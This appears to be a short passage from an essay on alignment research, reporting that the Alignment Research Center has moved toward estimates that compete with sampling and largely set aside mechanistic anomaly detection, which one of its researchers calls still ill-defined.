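Since then, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned to estimates that compete with sampling, and one of its researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View* that the critique predates much of this work. But he is hardly more optimistic than the critic about mechanistic anomaly detection. He says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues still think it is possible, but ARC has mostly set it aside while it tries to understand why models achieve a low loss.
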